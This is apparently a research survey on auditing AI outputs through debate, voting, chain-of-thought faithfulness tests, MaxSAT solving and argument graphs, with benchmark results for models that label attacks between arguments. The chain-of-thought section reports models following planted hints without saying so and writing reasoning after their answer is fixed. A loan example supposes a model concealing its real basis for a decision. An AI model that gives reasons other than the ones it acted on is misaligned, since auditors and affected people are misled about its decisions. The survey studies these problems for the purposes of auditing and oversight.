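Two different methods are called debate. In the first, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the theoretical case for this method. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a judge who can check only simple steps could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class includes all the acceptance problems discussed so far. The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes.

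*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a method that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each model answers with its reasoning, reads the other models' responses, and answers again. After several rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer, with no judge involved.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much discussion contributes by comparing debate with a vote on the models' first answers. Across seven benchmarks, a single copy of a small Qwen model averaged 72.1%. Five copies averaged 73.8% using the best form of debate and 76.9% by voting without discussion.

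Their explanation treats a model's belief as a set of counts. Suppose each model has three counts for 1937 and two for 1932, so it answers 1937 with a probability of 60%. Each model then hears one peer's answer and adds a count for that year. Its belief in 1937 rises to 4/6 with a probability of 60% and falls to 3/6 with a probability of 40%. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 60%, the same as before. Discussion changes individual beliefs but makes no progress on average. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

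In this account, a model learns only which answer its peer gave, so a good reason has no more influence than a bad one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this account alongside a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat voting under different assumptions. Choi and colleagues also improved debate by giving correct answers more influence, but a system can do this only if it has some way to recognize which answers are correct.

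Judged debate has produced mixed results too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development and another copy defend a false one. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Hearing from a single adviser did not help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

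*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a clue to the difference. In its tests on code and logic problems, one model proposed a solution, a second criticized or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarizing them.

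Removing the later rounds, in which the two models replied to each other, made no measurable difference. This raises a doubt about argumentation, which relies on replies to defend arguments. But a judge can often test an objection to code by working through an example. Replies may matter more for objections that are harder to test this way, such as a claim that someone misread a newspaper.

The transcript lets an auditor find an objection and see whether anyone answered it, but it does not determine the verdict. An auditor who removes one objection has to ask the judge again, and the verdict may change for an unrelated reason. The grounded game described earlier avoids this problem because its rules determine the winner once someone has supplied the attacks.

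Another approach is to find the step where the answers diverge. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, split each model's reasoning into steps and merge matching steps into a tree. At each fork, a model reads the shared steps and the next few on each branch, then picks a branch. In the bridge case, the branches might share the step "a newspaper item connects the bridge with 1932" but differ on whether the item reports the opening or the start of construction. With small models, the method was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than voting. The tree shows the auditor where the answers diverge, but the choice of branch still depends on one model's judgment.

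### Written reasoning

A model's step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, often serves as the justification for its answer. An auditor can check the steps for mistakes, but needs other tests to tell whether the model used those steps to reach its answer.

By the usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg, a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction" (quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, 2026). *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. A model that had already reached 1937 could write a derivation that is sufficient but not necessary.

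*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several ways to test this. Researchers can ask for the answer before any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, or replace the reasoning with filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model did not need the text. In another test, the prompt includes a hint that points to a wrong answer. Studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that models frequently follow such hints without mentioning them.

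The same review cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't reach the answer without it. On easier questions it may be "performative", where the model keeps generating text long after its answer is fixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that unfaithful reasoning is also frequent in natural settings, without planted hints, and that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It is unclear whether larger models are more faithful, since *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* report opposite trends.

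Most of these tests assess a whole response, while an auditor usually disputes one step. *Position* (2026) comes closer with a test that changes a factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a model gives the newspaper item as its reason for answering 1932, the auditor can remove the item and ask again. If the answer is still 1932, that suggests the item was not decisive. The test requires access to the same model, so a stored record is not enough.

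### Constraint solving

Constraint solving looks for the best set of answers that fit together. Each answer gets a weight, usually based on the model's confidence, and so does each constraint, such as "these two answers contradict each other". A weighted MaxSAT solver then chooses which answers to keep to minimize the total weight of rejected answers and broken constraints.

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to yes-or-no questions about animals and plants. If a model's answers imply that a swallow is both a bird and a fish, the solver rejects the claim whose rejection carries the smaller penalty. The 2,612 constraints came from existing databases, so no model had to detect contradictions.

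A year later, *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) used a classifier to supply the constraints. In one of the paper's examples, a model's first choice for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. The classifier marks a contradiction, and the solver switches Afghanistan to the model's second choice, Kabul. On the questions from *BeliefBank*, the paper's system, ConCoRD, raised one model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) from 0.831 to 0.914. With the database constraints, the score reached only 0.862, so better-founded constraints don't guarantee better answers.

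For the bridge, suppose that (a) has weight 9, (b) 6 and (c) 5. A classifier marks (a) as contradicting both (b) and (c), and each contradiction has weight 10:

| Answers kept | Weight rejected | Constraints broken | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a), (b), (c) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| (a), (b) | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| (a), (c) | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| (b), (c) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (a) | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The remaining options have penalties of 14 or more, so the solver keeps (b) and (c), which gives the answer 1937. Grounded and preferred semantics accept the same two arguments.

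Now suppose the model's confidence in the plaque is lower, and the weight of (b) falls to 3. Keeping (b) and (c) still means dropping a weight of 9, but keeping only (a) now means dropping 8. The answer becomes 1932, and the solver rejects (c) even though nobody has answered it. In argumentation terms, {a} is conflict-free but not admissible. MaxSAT doesn't require the claims it keeps to be defended against objections, so an objection can lose because the claims on its side weigh too little.

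Adding (d) shows the same thing. Suppose (b) has weight 6 again, and (c) and (d) are joined by a contradiction of weight 10. If (d) has weight 1, the solver keeps (b) and (c), with a penalty of 10. If (d) has weight 3, the penalty for that set rises to 12, and the solver switches to (a) and (d), with a penalty of 11. A small change in confidence moves the answer from 1937 to 1932, while the grounded semantics leaves the year undecided in both cases. The solver would give the same result if (c) were the objection to (d), because a contradiction has no direction.

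The trade-off gives a year to the mapmaker who has to print one tomorrow, and it may limit the damage from a false contradiction. ConCoRD gives a contradiction less weight when the classifier is unsure of it, so two conflicting answers can both survive if they are strong enough, whereas an ordinary attack always applies in full. But this depends on reliable weights, and Chejarla's experiments suggest that a model's stated confidence is a weak guide. ConCoRD also has a setting for how much the model's confidence counts relative to consistency. Mitchell and colleagues tuned it on validation data and found that the best value varied from task to task, so an auditor needs to know which value the system used.

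Since ConCoRD's classifier compares answers in pairs, it would miss the conflict among A, B and their total, as a pairwise attack labeller does. A solver can handle such a conflict if it has a rule with several premises. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, get such rules by asking a model for reasons for each candidate answer, then for reasons behind those. They also ask the model whether each statement is true and each rule holds. Their system made the answers 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent without reducing accuracy.

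Rejecting a reason still has a different effect here than in an argument graph. If the solver rejects the statement that the newspaper item reports the opening, the rule "if the item reports the opening, the bridge opened in 1932" holds trivially, and 1932 keeps whatever weight the model gave it directly. In ASPIC+, an argument fails if one of its premises fails.

Some newer systems have the model revise its conflicting answers. Salla and colleagues check each answer to a series of related questions against the earlier answers. When they conflict, a solver identifies a group of answers that cannot all be true, and the model revises one or more of them. This raised the share of consistent sets of answers from 56% to 94%. The method tries to revise the newest answer first, so an early mistake may remain while a later, correct answer is changed to fit it. The record should therefore include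 the order of the questions.

An exact solver can prove that the translated constraints are consistent, but not that the translation is correct. Replacing the solver with a learned model removes even the proof of consistency. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, mentions learned checkers that agree with exact ones 95% of the time, and warns that "an approximate consistency check is not a certificate".

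### When both statements can be true

All these methods can discard a true statement, as they would in the bridge case if output (e), about trains and cars, is right. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* tests whether models can produce explanations like (e). For example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" can both be true if she buys it for her coworkers.

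An explanation succeeds if it does not contradict the first statement and, together with that statement, implies the second. The best of 13 models gave successful explanations for 62.6% of the statement pairs, as judged by another model. Longer reasoning was associated with less success, even after the researchers adjusted for how contradictory people found each pair.

The test measures only whether an explanation would reconcile the statements, so the explanation's truth still has to be checked later. The story about trains and cars would pass even if no train ever crossed the bridge. A system that drops the conflict because of this story replaces a visible disagreement with an unsupported claim. Recording (e) as an argument in the graph would be safer, because others could still challenge it.

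### Comparing the records

The following comparison assumes that each record includes everything the method used, and that nobody runs the models again:

| Method | Can an outsider recompute the result? | Find the faulty step? | Contest it with a known effect? | See what produced the model's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Yes | No | Only by changing votes | No |
| Debate ending in a vote | Only the final count | Sometimes, from the transcript | Only by changing final votes | No |
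| Judged debate | No | Sometimes, from the transcript | No | No |
| Written reasoning | No, unless each step follows by a fixed rule | Often, if the mistake is in the text | No | Sometimes, but the text alone can't confirm it |
| MaxSAT | Yes | It shows the conflict, but not which side is wrong | Yes, by changing a weight or constraint | No |
| Argument graph | Yes | Yes, if the mistake is in a recorded argument or attack | Yes, by changing an argument or attack | No |

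MaxSAT comes closest to an argument graph, but in practice it also requires critics to justify weights. Someone who thinks that (c) misreads the newspaper can say so in an argument graph and add (d). In the MaxSAT example, they also have to give (d) a weight and explain why it should be 3 and not 1.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Kassner and colleagues call the explanations of their 2023 system faithful, which is fair in the sense that they attribute the beliefs to the whole system, meaning the language model together with the solver. In their opening example, the model outputs that giraffes and spiders both give live birth, with higher confidence for spiders. The solver rejects the claim about spiders, and the system answers "giraffe". The graph shows why the system gave that answer, but not why the model's confidence was higher for spiders.

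So "faithful" can mean that the verdict follows from the record, or that the record reflects the model's own computation. An argument graph can guarantee the first, provided the system reports exactly what the semantics accepts. No calculation on the graph can establish the second, because it depends on what happened inside the model.

Someone who only wants to know when the bridge opened may not need the second. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, and an auditor can likewise visit the plaque and read the newspaper. Unlike a proof, however, a defeasible argument can lose to an objection missing from the record. A model that had settled on 1937 in advance might never produce (d), and the graph would then support 1937 for lack of an objection. The auditor can deal with this by asking other people and models to look for objections, without working out why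 the first model missed one.

Some arguments, such as "the plaque looks original", rest only on the model's assertion. With no photograph to inspect, the auditor needs to know how reliable the model is. Someone could measure that on plaques of known age without knowing how the model tells them apart.

Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason, when it actually based the recommendation on the applicant's address. The argument about income may be sound, and the refusal may be correct under the lender's rules. But if someone auditing the model itself used that argument to predict how the model would treat other applicants, some of those predictions would be wrong.

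Even if the decision were computed from an argument graph, the applicant's address could still influence which arguments the model generates. The model might include the objection about income for an applicant on one street but omit it for someone with the same income on another. An auditor might find nothing wrong with either graph alone, so they would have to compare the two, or change the address on one application and rerun the model.

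## Tests of models at labelling attacks and computing acceptance

A system that turns AI outputs into an argument graph has to label the attacks and then compute which arguments to accept. One model could do both in a single request, but researchers have tested models on each task separately, with very different results.

### How far people agree about attacks

Researchers normally score a labeller against labels made by people. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, had three experts on EU politics label 481 pairs of arguments from debates in the European Parliament. The experts decided whether one argument attacked the other, supported it, or did neither. Two of them labelled each pair. They agreed on 76.6% of the pairs, and the third expert settled the rest.

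Two people will sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected from chance, then:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two people each label 15 of 100 pairs as attacks, 15 as supports and 70 as neither. If they assigned these labels at random, they would agree on 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.70² = 53.5% of the pairs. If they actually agree on 77 pairs, kappa is (0.77 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535), or about 0.51.

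In the parliamentary study, kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, and some topics were harder than others. This is fair to moderate agreement by the usual conventions. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as typical of argument mining, the extraction of arguments and their relations from text.

These figures cover all three labels together. A graph that contains only attacks depends on agreement about attacks, which could be lower. In the example, the 77 agreements could consist of 61 unrelated pairs, 8 supports and 8 attacks. Each person would then have marked seven attacks that the other did not, so they would agree on only 8 of the 22 pairs that at least one of them called an attack.

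### How accurately models label relations

Cunningham and colleagues gave the same pairs to several models, with and without examples in the prompt:

| Model | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 65% | 55% |
| Qwen3 30B | 64% | 45% |

A small Llama model that other researchers had trained on eight existing datasets of argument relations scored 21% on parliamentary speeches, worse than picking one of the three labels at random. Its training did not carry over to the speeches.

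The gap between the best model and the experts is probably larger than the published figures of 74% and 76.6% suggest. The 76.6% is how often two experts agreed with each other, while the 74% is how often the model matched the final labels, after a third expert had settled the disagreements. If the third expert always sided with one of the other two, those two matched the final labels about 88% of the time on average, because they matched on all of the agreed pairs and half of the rest. That comparison favors the experts, since their own judgments went into the final labels. Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

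One of the study's examples contains a clear mistake. A paragraph of a parliamentary resolution called for the EU to continue its Better Regulation programme and report on its progress. From a summary of the debate, Claude Haiku extracted one attack on this paragraph, a sentence in which a member criticized the resolution for favoring large companies and so perhaps worsening inequality. This complaint is about the resolution as a whole and is hard to read as a reason to stop the programme or the progress reports.

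A labeller that treats general hostility as an attack on every paragraph could cause all of them to be rejected, because one unanswered attack is enough to reject an argument. In the graphs that Cunningham and colleagues built for two debates, no paragraph belonged to any preferred extension, under a version of the semantics that also accounts for support. The members may have left every paragraph with an unanswered objection, but false attacks would produce the same result.

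### Taking sides is a different task

Models have scored much higher on a task that looks similar. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on two large collections of arguments about public controversies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 91.9% on Args.me, which comes from debate websites, and 78.0% on UKP, a set of sentences about eight topics such as abortion and nuclear energy.

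Both collections record whether a text is for or against a thesis, but not which other arguments it attacks. In the bridge case, outputs (a) and (d) support the thesis that the bridge opened in 1932, and (b) and (c) oppose it. If a system turned these labels into attacks between every pair of opponents, the plaque and the remark about how to read a newspaper would attack each other, which makes no sense. Every attack would also be mutual, so the grounded extension would be empty instead of containing (d).

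The difference between the two scores is still informative because the datasets use different labels. Args.me has two, for and against, while UKP has a third for sentences that make no argument about the topic. The most common error was to find an argument in one of these sentences. An attack labeller has the same problem on a larger scale, because most pairs in a long list of outputs are unrelated.

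Accuracy is a poor measure when few of the possible attacks are real. Suppose that 50 of the 2,450 possible attacks among fifty outputs are real, and that a labeller finds 90% of them but wrongly marks 5% of the other 2,400 as attacks. About 95% of its labels would be correct, but 120 of the 165 attacks it marked would be false. A labeller that marked no attacks would be right about 98% of the time. An auditor should therefore check how many of the marked attacks are real and how many of the real attacks the labeller found.

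*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, combining 46 tasks from 33 earlier datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, with an average F1 score on argument mining of 0.536 without examples and 0.597 with them. Only four of the 16 mining tasks require a model to identify attacks, so the average is a poor measure of that skill.

Several of the other mining tasks concern an earlier step, finding where the arguments in a text begin and end. On one set of web discussions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.212 at this, and the best model trained specifically for the task scored 0.270. The scoring is strict, since a passage counts only if its boundaries exactly match those marked by humans. But a labeller can't connect an argument that the system missed at this step. Studies that start from ready-made pairs don't measure this source of error.

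### Where the mistakes come from

Pietroń and colleagues also sorted the errors of their three best models. The largest group, about 6,900 cases, involved words such as "but" and "although". In one example, the speaker strongly supports the constitutional right to bear arms but says that something must be done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The main point comes after the "but", and one model missed it. A labeller with the same weakness could record an attack on a view that the speaker had only conceded in passing.

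Another group of errors came from words that refer to something earlier, such as "that" or "this". In 433 cases, a model misidentified what the word referred to and chose the opposite side. This is a particular risk with AI outputs. Output (d) begins "That reading of the newspaper item is wrong", and a labeller that sees it next to (a), without (c), could easily assume it means the reading in (a). The labeller would then mark (d) as attacking the argument it defends.

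Some errors depended on the topic. In the death penalty debate, 43% of the three models' errors were neutral sentences classified as opposing the death penalty. In the marijuana debate, the largest group of errors (33%) was neutral sentences classified as favoring legalization. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that the models associate each topic with the side that appeared most often in training. If so, false attacks in a graph would fall mostly on one side of the dispute, and adding more arguments on the same topic would not average them out.

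### Wording, repetition and order

The wording of the prompt affects accuracy even when the arguments stay the same. Pietroń and colleagues used four prompts for the same task, which differed in how fully they explained it and in whether the model had to answer with a word or a single letter. Answers in words were more accurate on average. Combining the four answers by majority vote, with the model's stated confidence to break ties, raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points on UKP and 2.8 on Args.me. GPT-5.2 gained less on UKP, rising from 78.0% to 80.4%, and the smaller gpt-oss-120b overtook it with 82.1%.

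Examples in the prompt can also reduce accuracy, as when Qwen3's fell from 64% to 45%. The prompt in the parliamentary study contained one example of support and one of attack, but no unrelated pair, which may have led the weaker models to find relations between unrelated arguments. An audit record should therefore include the full prompt, with any examples, because a different prompt might have produced a different graph.

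Repeating the same prompt reveals much less. Pietroń and colleagues ran the same prompts three times on every model except GPT-5.2, and the models with more than 8 billion parameters mostly gave the same labels each time. Their Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to more than two sets of labels, was above 0.8, while the human annotators of UKP had a kappa of 0.723. So a model can be more consistent across runs than people are with one another and still be wrong about a fifth of the time. An auditor who marked only the attacks that changed between runs as uncertain would record many disputed ones as certain.

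These prompts varied the instructions but not the arguments. To find out whether a labeller treats a paraphrase like the original, a tester would have to reword the arguments, as c′ rewords (c), and check that the arrows stay the same. Swapping the order of the two arguments in the prompt would be another useful check. In ArgBench, when the model Mistral-22b had to judge whether one argument was better or worse than another, it chose "better" in 89% of cases, and in 93% after seeing examples. Ajjour and colleagues interpret this as a preference for positive labels. If a labeller had a similar bias when choosing the direction of an attack, the arrow could depend on the order in which the arguments were listed.

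Some systems deliberately take the order of arguments into account. In the graphs of the original parliamentary debates, speakers' arguments could attack only earlier ones. This makes sense for a debate, where people respond to what they have heard, and it halves the number of possible attacks. But the outputs of several models may have no meaningful order. In the bridge case, the rule would in effect rank the later source above the earlier one. With (c) and (d) last, the answer is 1937 if (a) arrives before (b), and 1932 if (b) arrives before (a), so it would depend on which model took longer to respond.

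### Testing a labeller without correct answers

Human labels are expensive, so signs of error that can be found without them would be useful. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) counts attacks between two arguments by the same speaker as a sign of error, on the assumption that people seldom argue against themselves. It compares two ways of getting labels from a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, on ten short debates written for the test.

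The first method asks the model for a label. The second compares the probabilities (reported as logarithms, or log-probabilities) that the model gives to "Attack", "Support" and "Unrelated" as its next word. It records an attack only if "Attack" has a higher probability than the other two combined.

| | Asking for a label | Using log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs labelled as attacks | 32.6% | 45.6% |
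| Share of those attacks between arguments by the same speaker | 17.75% | 7.17% |
| Same-speaker attacks, as a share of all pairs | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Attacks on another speaker, as a share of all pairs | 26.8% | 42.3% |

The last two rows, which follow from the first two, show that part of the improvement comes from a larger total number of attacks. The second method drew fewer same-speaker attacks, but it also drew many more attacks between different speakers, which further lowered the same-speaker share.

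Some of the attacks that disappeared were plainly wrong. In a debate about a carbon tax, a speaker called Arthur says that nobody can ignore the economic reality for the people of Birmingham, and then that the tax raises costs for households and firms. The first method labelled the statement about costs as an attack on the earlier statement, though it obviously supports it. The second method labelled it as support.

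But the share of same-speaker attacks is not an error rate, because people do correct themselves, raise objections to their own view and occasionally contradict themselves. Nobody labelled the relations in these debates by hand, so the extra attacks between different speakers could be real ones that the first method missed, or new mistakes. The second method's prompt also names the speaker of each argument, so a model that assumed that people never attack their own arguments and that opponents always attack each other's would do very well on this measure without reading the arguments.

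The measure is even less suitable when the speakers are AI models, because one reason to build a graph is to find where a single model contradicts itself. A labeller that avoided marking attacks between two outputs from the same model would score better on this measure but would hide those contradictions.

Log-probabilities could be more useful for recording doubt. For one pair of Arthur's statements, the probability of the chosen label was only six percentage points higher than that of the other two combined, or about 53% against 47%. A system could mark an attack with such a small margin as uncertain, but someone would first have to check against human labels whether such attacks are wrong more often. Alfano and colleagues call their rule a simple heuristic.

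### Computing acceptance from a finished graph

Correct answers for tests of computing acceptance are easy to get, because a program can produce them. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, generated random graphs of 6 to 25 arguments and asked models for the grounded extension. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right arguments.

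| Model | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the task | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on the task | 97% |

The untrained models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but their errors are still worth knowing. Sometimes a model cited an attack that was not in the graph, or accepted an argument and then treated it as rejected a few steps later. Sometimes it stopped too early and left arguments undecided when one more round would have settled them.

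Training used 60,000 graphs, each with a written solution that followed the procedure step by step. The written steps made little difference on graphs of the same size as those in training, but a big difference on larger graphs, with 26 to 35 arguments. On these, Qwen2.5 found the right extension 68% of the time when trained on answers alone, 72% when also shown the result of each step, and 85% when shown the reason for each step as well. The models seem to have learned something of the procedure, but not well enough to carry it out reliably on graphs somewhat larger than those in training.

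The 97% accuracy would be of little use to an auditor, because three records in a hundred would still contain a wrong result and the auditor could not tell from the records which three. Li and colleagues also note that they did not study how to turn a real situation into a graph.

### Starting from premises and rules

The most recent test, *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), starts from premises, rules and preferences in ASPIC+, so a model also has to construct the arguments and work out the attacks before it can say what to accept. The benchmark has 1,440 problems in twelve kinds of task. Six require an analysis, such as finding the status of certain claims. The other six require a change to the premises, rules or preferences that produces a given result, such as the defeat of an accepted claim. Eleven tasks use grounded semantics, and the other specifies a semantics for each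 question.

Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models. None were from Anthropic, and those from OpenAI were all open models. A problem counted as solved only if the whole answer was right. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, solving 82.4% of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 62.9%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0% and Qwen3.5-27B 39.3%.

When asked for the statuses of several claims under grounded semantics, Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.7 out of 100 with partial credit but got only 35.8% of the problems completely right. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 89.7 with partial credit and got 34.2% completely right. Formatting errors explain almost none of the failures on the analysis tasks, since only six of the 11,671 failed answers were correct answers in the wrong layout.

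Qwen3.5-27B got 72.5% of the simplest third of these status problems completely right, but only 10.0% of the most complex third. Its partial score fell much less, from 95.1 to 84.5. The errors tended to involve claims with long derivations and claims whose correct status was undecided. Errors on undecided claims are more worrying for an audit, because reporting such a claim as accepted or rejected makes an open dispute look settled.

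Even the leading model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had trouble with a task similar to an auditor's. The model is given a claim that is not accepted and must find where the claim's support fails and which arguments are responsible. Gemini scored 93.6 with partial credit but was completely right only 57.5% of the time. A model's explanation of why a claim failed will therefore usually get much right but often include at least one mistake.

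The results also depended on how an argument's strength was determined. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the problems where strength depended on the last rule used and 71.8% of those where it depended on the argument's weakest part. The comparison is rough because the two sets contained different problems. On some tasks, other models showed the opposite pattern.

Deveci and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding it for answers that a program had checked. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Nearly all the gain came from tasks that require a change, where the rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On the analysis tasks, it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. After training, the model could defeat an accepted claim about nine times in ten, but it was still poor at identifying which claims were accepted.

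That combination could be useful in an audit, since a program can check each proposed objection and discard those that don't work. A reviewer could use such a model to find a premise or rule that would overturn an answer, then look for evidence of it. Someone who wants a particular answer could also use it to find out what to add to get it, since the program checks only whether the addition would work, not whether it is true.

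### What to leave to a solver

A conventional program, or solver, can compute acceptance without any of these errors. Deveci and colleagues checked their solver against a separately written one on 11,400 sets of premises and rules. The results matched for every status under grounded semantics and for every question about other semantics. The solvers differed only in how they identify rules with the same content, a difference that changed no model's overall score by more than 0.1 percentage points.

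There is therefore little reason to let a language model compute acceptance in a system that someone will have to audit. The model can propose arguments and attacks, the system can store them, and a solver can compute which arguments are accepted. If a user wants the result in ordinary language, a model can write the explanation, but the system should check each step against the solver's output before showing the explanation to the user.

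With this division, any error in the result must come from the arguments and attacks, where models are weakest and no program can supply the right answer. Even a perfect score on ArgGYM would not change that, because it would show only that a model can reason from premises and rules that someone else has written down.

### When there is no single correct graph

Scoring a model's labels assumes that each pair has a correct label, which is doubtful for many pairs. Pietroń and colleagues re-examined 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the original annotators. A new annotator considered 205 of them borderline and labelled 90 of those differently from the original, matching the model's label in 83 cases. The new annotator changed only six of the other 237 labels.

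By this count, the model was wrong in 355 of the 442 cases and arguably right in the other 87. If the 442 cases came from the 2,000 abortion sentences in the study's sample, counting the 87 as correct would raise the model's accuracy on those sentences from about 78% to about 82%. But the check covered only cases where the model and the original annotators disagreed. Some labels they agreed on may also be wrong, and correcting those would lower the score. Pietroń and colleagues treat the exercise as a pilot and draw only a modest conclusion.

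Neutral sentences can be hard to tell apart from opposing arguments. In one of their examples, a sentence says that the Supreme Court conceded defects in death penalty laws in the early 1970s, and that later changes have barely altered them. The original annotators labelled it neutral, while a model labelled it an argument against the death penalty. Pietroń and colleagues count the model's label as an error, but many readers would probably agree with the model.

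Pietroń and colleagues suggest explicit rules for rhetorical questions, statistics and implied criticism. Such rules could lead two people to draw the same graph more often, but their agreement would partly reflect the rules. If the rules say that a statistic never counts as an attack, everyone who follows them will leave the arrow out, even where the statistic is a good reason to reject a claim. The record should therefore include the rules so that people can dispute them.

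Other disagreements, such as whether (d) undercuts (c) or the two attack each other, would remain whatever instructions the experts were given. If a third expert picks one reading, the final label doesn't show that there were two, and a model that chose the other loses a point for a reasonable answer.

Keeping both labels and treating the attack as uncertain would be more honest. This is practical for a small dispute. The four bridge outputs have 12 possible attacks. If people disagreed about these as often as the experts did about the parliamentary pairs, about three would be in doubt, which gives at most eight completions. With fifty outputs, the same rate would leave more than 570 attacks in doubt. The real number should be lower, since most pairs in a long list are obviously unrelated, but reviewers would still have to start with the doubts that are relevant to the answer.

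This suggests a different way to test labellers. A tester could have several people draw complete graphs of the same dispute, run a solver on each, and record the resulting answers. If every human graph gives 1937 and the model's graph gives 1932, the model has made a mistake that matters, even if it labelled nearly every pair correctly. If the human graphs are split between the two years, the tester should not penalize the model for giving either one, but should penalize it for reporting that year as settled.

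## Experiments in which an accepted set of arguments guides the answer

A complete system has to build the argument graph from raw text and then give the user an answer. How it gets from the accepted set to that answer matters to an auditor. Some systems show the accepted set to a language model and let it write the answer, while others take the answer directly from the set.

### From retrieved passages to an accepted set

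Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, present a method for factual questions called Qlt-Arg. It begins once a search has returned five or ten passages:

1. Each passage becomes one argument.
2. A language model decides whether each pair of passages contradict each other, support each other, or do neither. The method ignores uncertain or mixed pairs.
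3. A second model gives each passage a credibility score. When two passages contradict each other, the one with the higher score attacks the other.
4. A program computes the grounded extension.
5. A language model reads the question, all the passages, their scores and the list of accepted passages, and then answers.

In the experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked the contradictions and wrote the answers. The scores came from Jev, a model that rates fixed options instead of writing text.

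Step 3 means that nobody has to judge which of two passages is an objection to the other, because the scores settle the direction. To see what this does to the bridge dispute, suppose that (a) scores 0.60, (b) 0.50 and (d) 0.30, and that the language model finds the same three conflicts as before:

| | (c) scores 0.55 | (c) scores 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | (a) on (b), (a) on (c), (c) on (d) | (a) on (b), (c) on (a), (c) on (d) |
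| Grounded extension | {a, d} | {b, c} |
| Year | 1932 | 1937 |

The original graph left the year open. Here a small change in one score can decide between the two dates, and the size of the gap between scores has no effect. In either case, output (d) also can't attack (c), even though (d) is only an objection to (c).

Passages with equal scores don't attack each other. If (a) and (b) were the only passages and had the same score, the grounded extension would contain both, so the system would accept both 1932 and 1937. It would also accept both dates if the language model's output left it unclear whether the passages conflict and the method dropped the pair. An incomplete graph would have recorded that uncertainty.

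Because scores always fall along an attack, the graphs have no cycles. By Dung's theorem, grounded and preferred semantics therefore accept the same passages, so no experiment with Qlt-Arg can show which of the two is better. Every passage is also either accepted or rejected, never undecided, so the accepted set cannot show that a dispute is still open.

### The pepper and the esophagus

One test question is whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's esophagus. The correct answer is no, because the man tore his esophagus by retching and vomiting after he ate the pepper.

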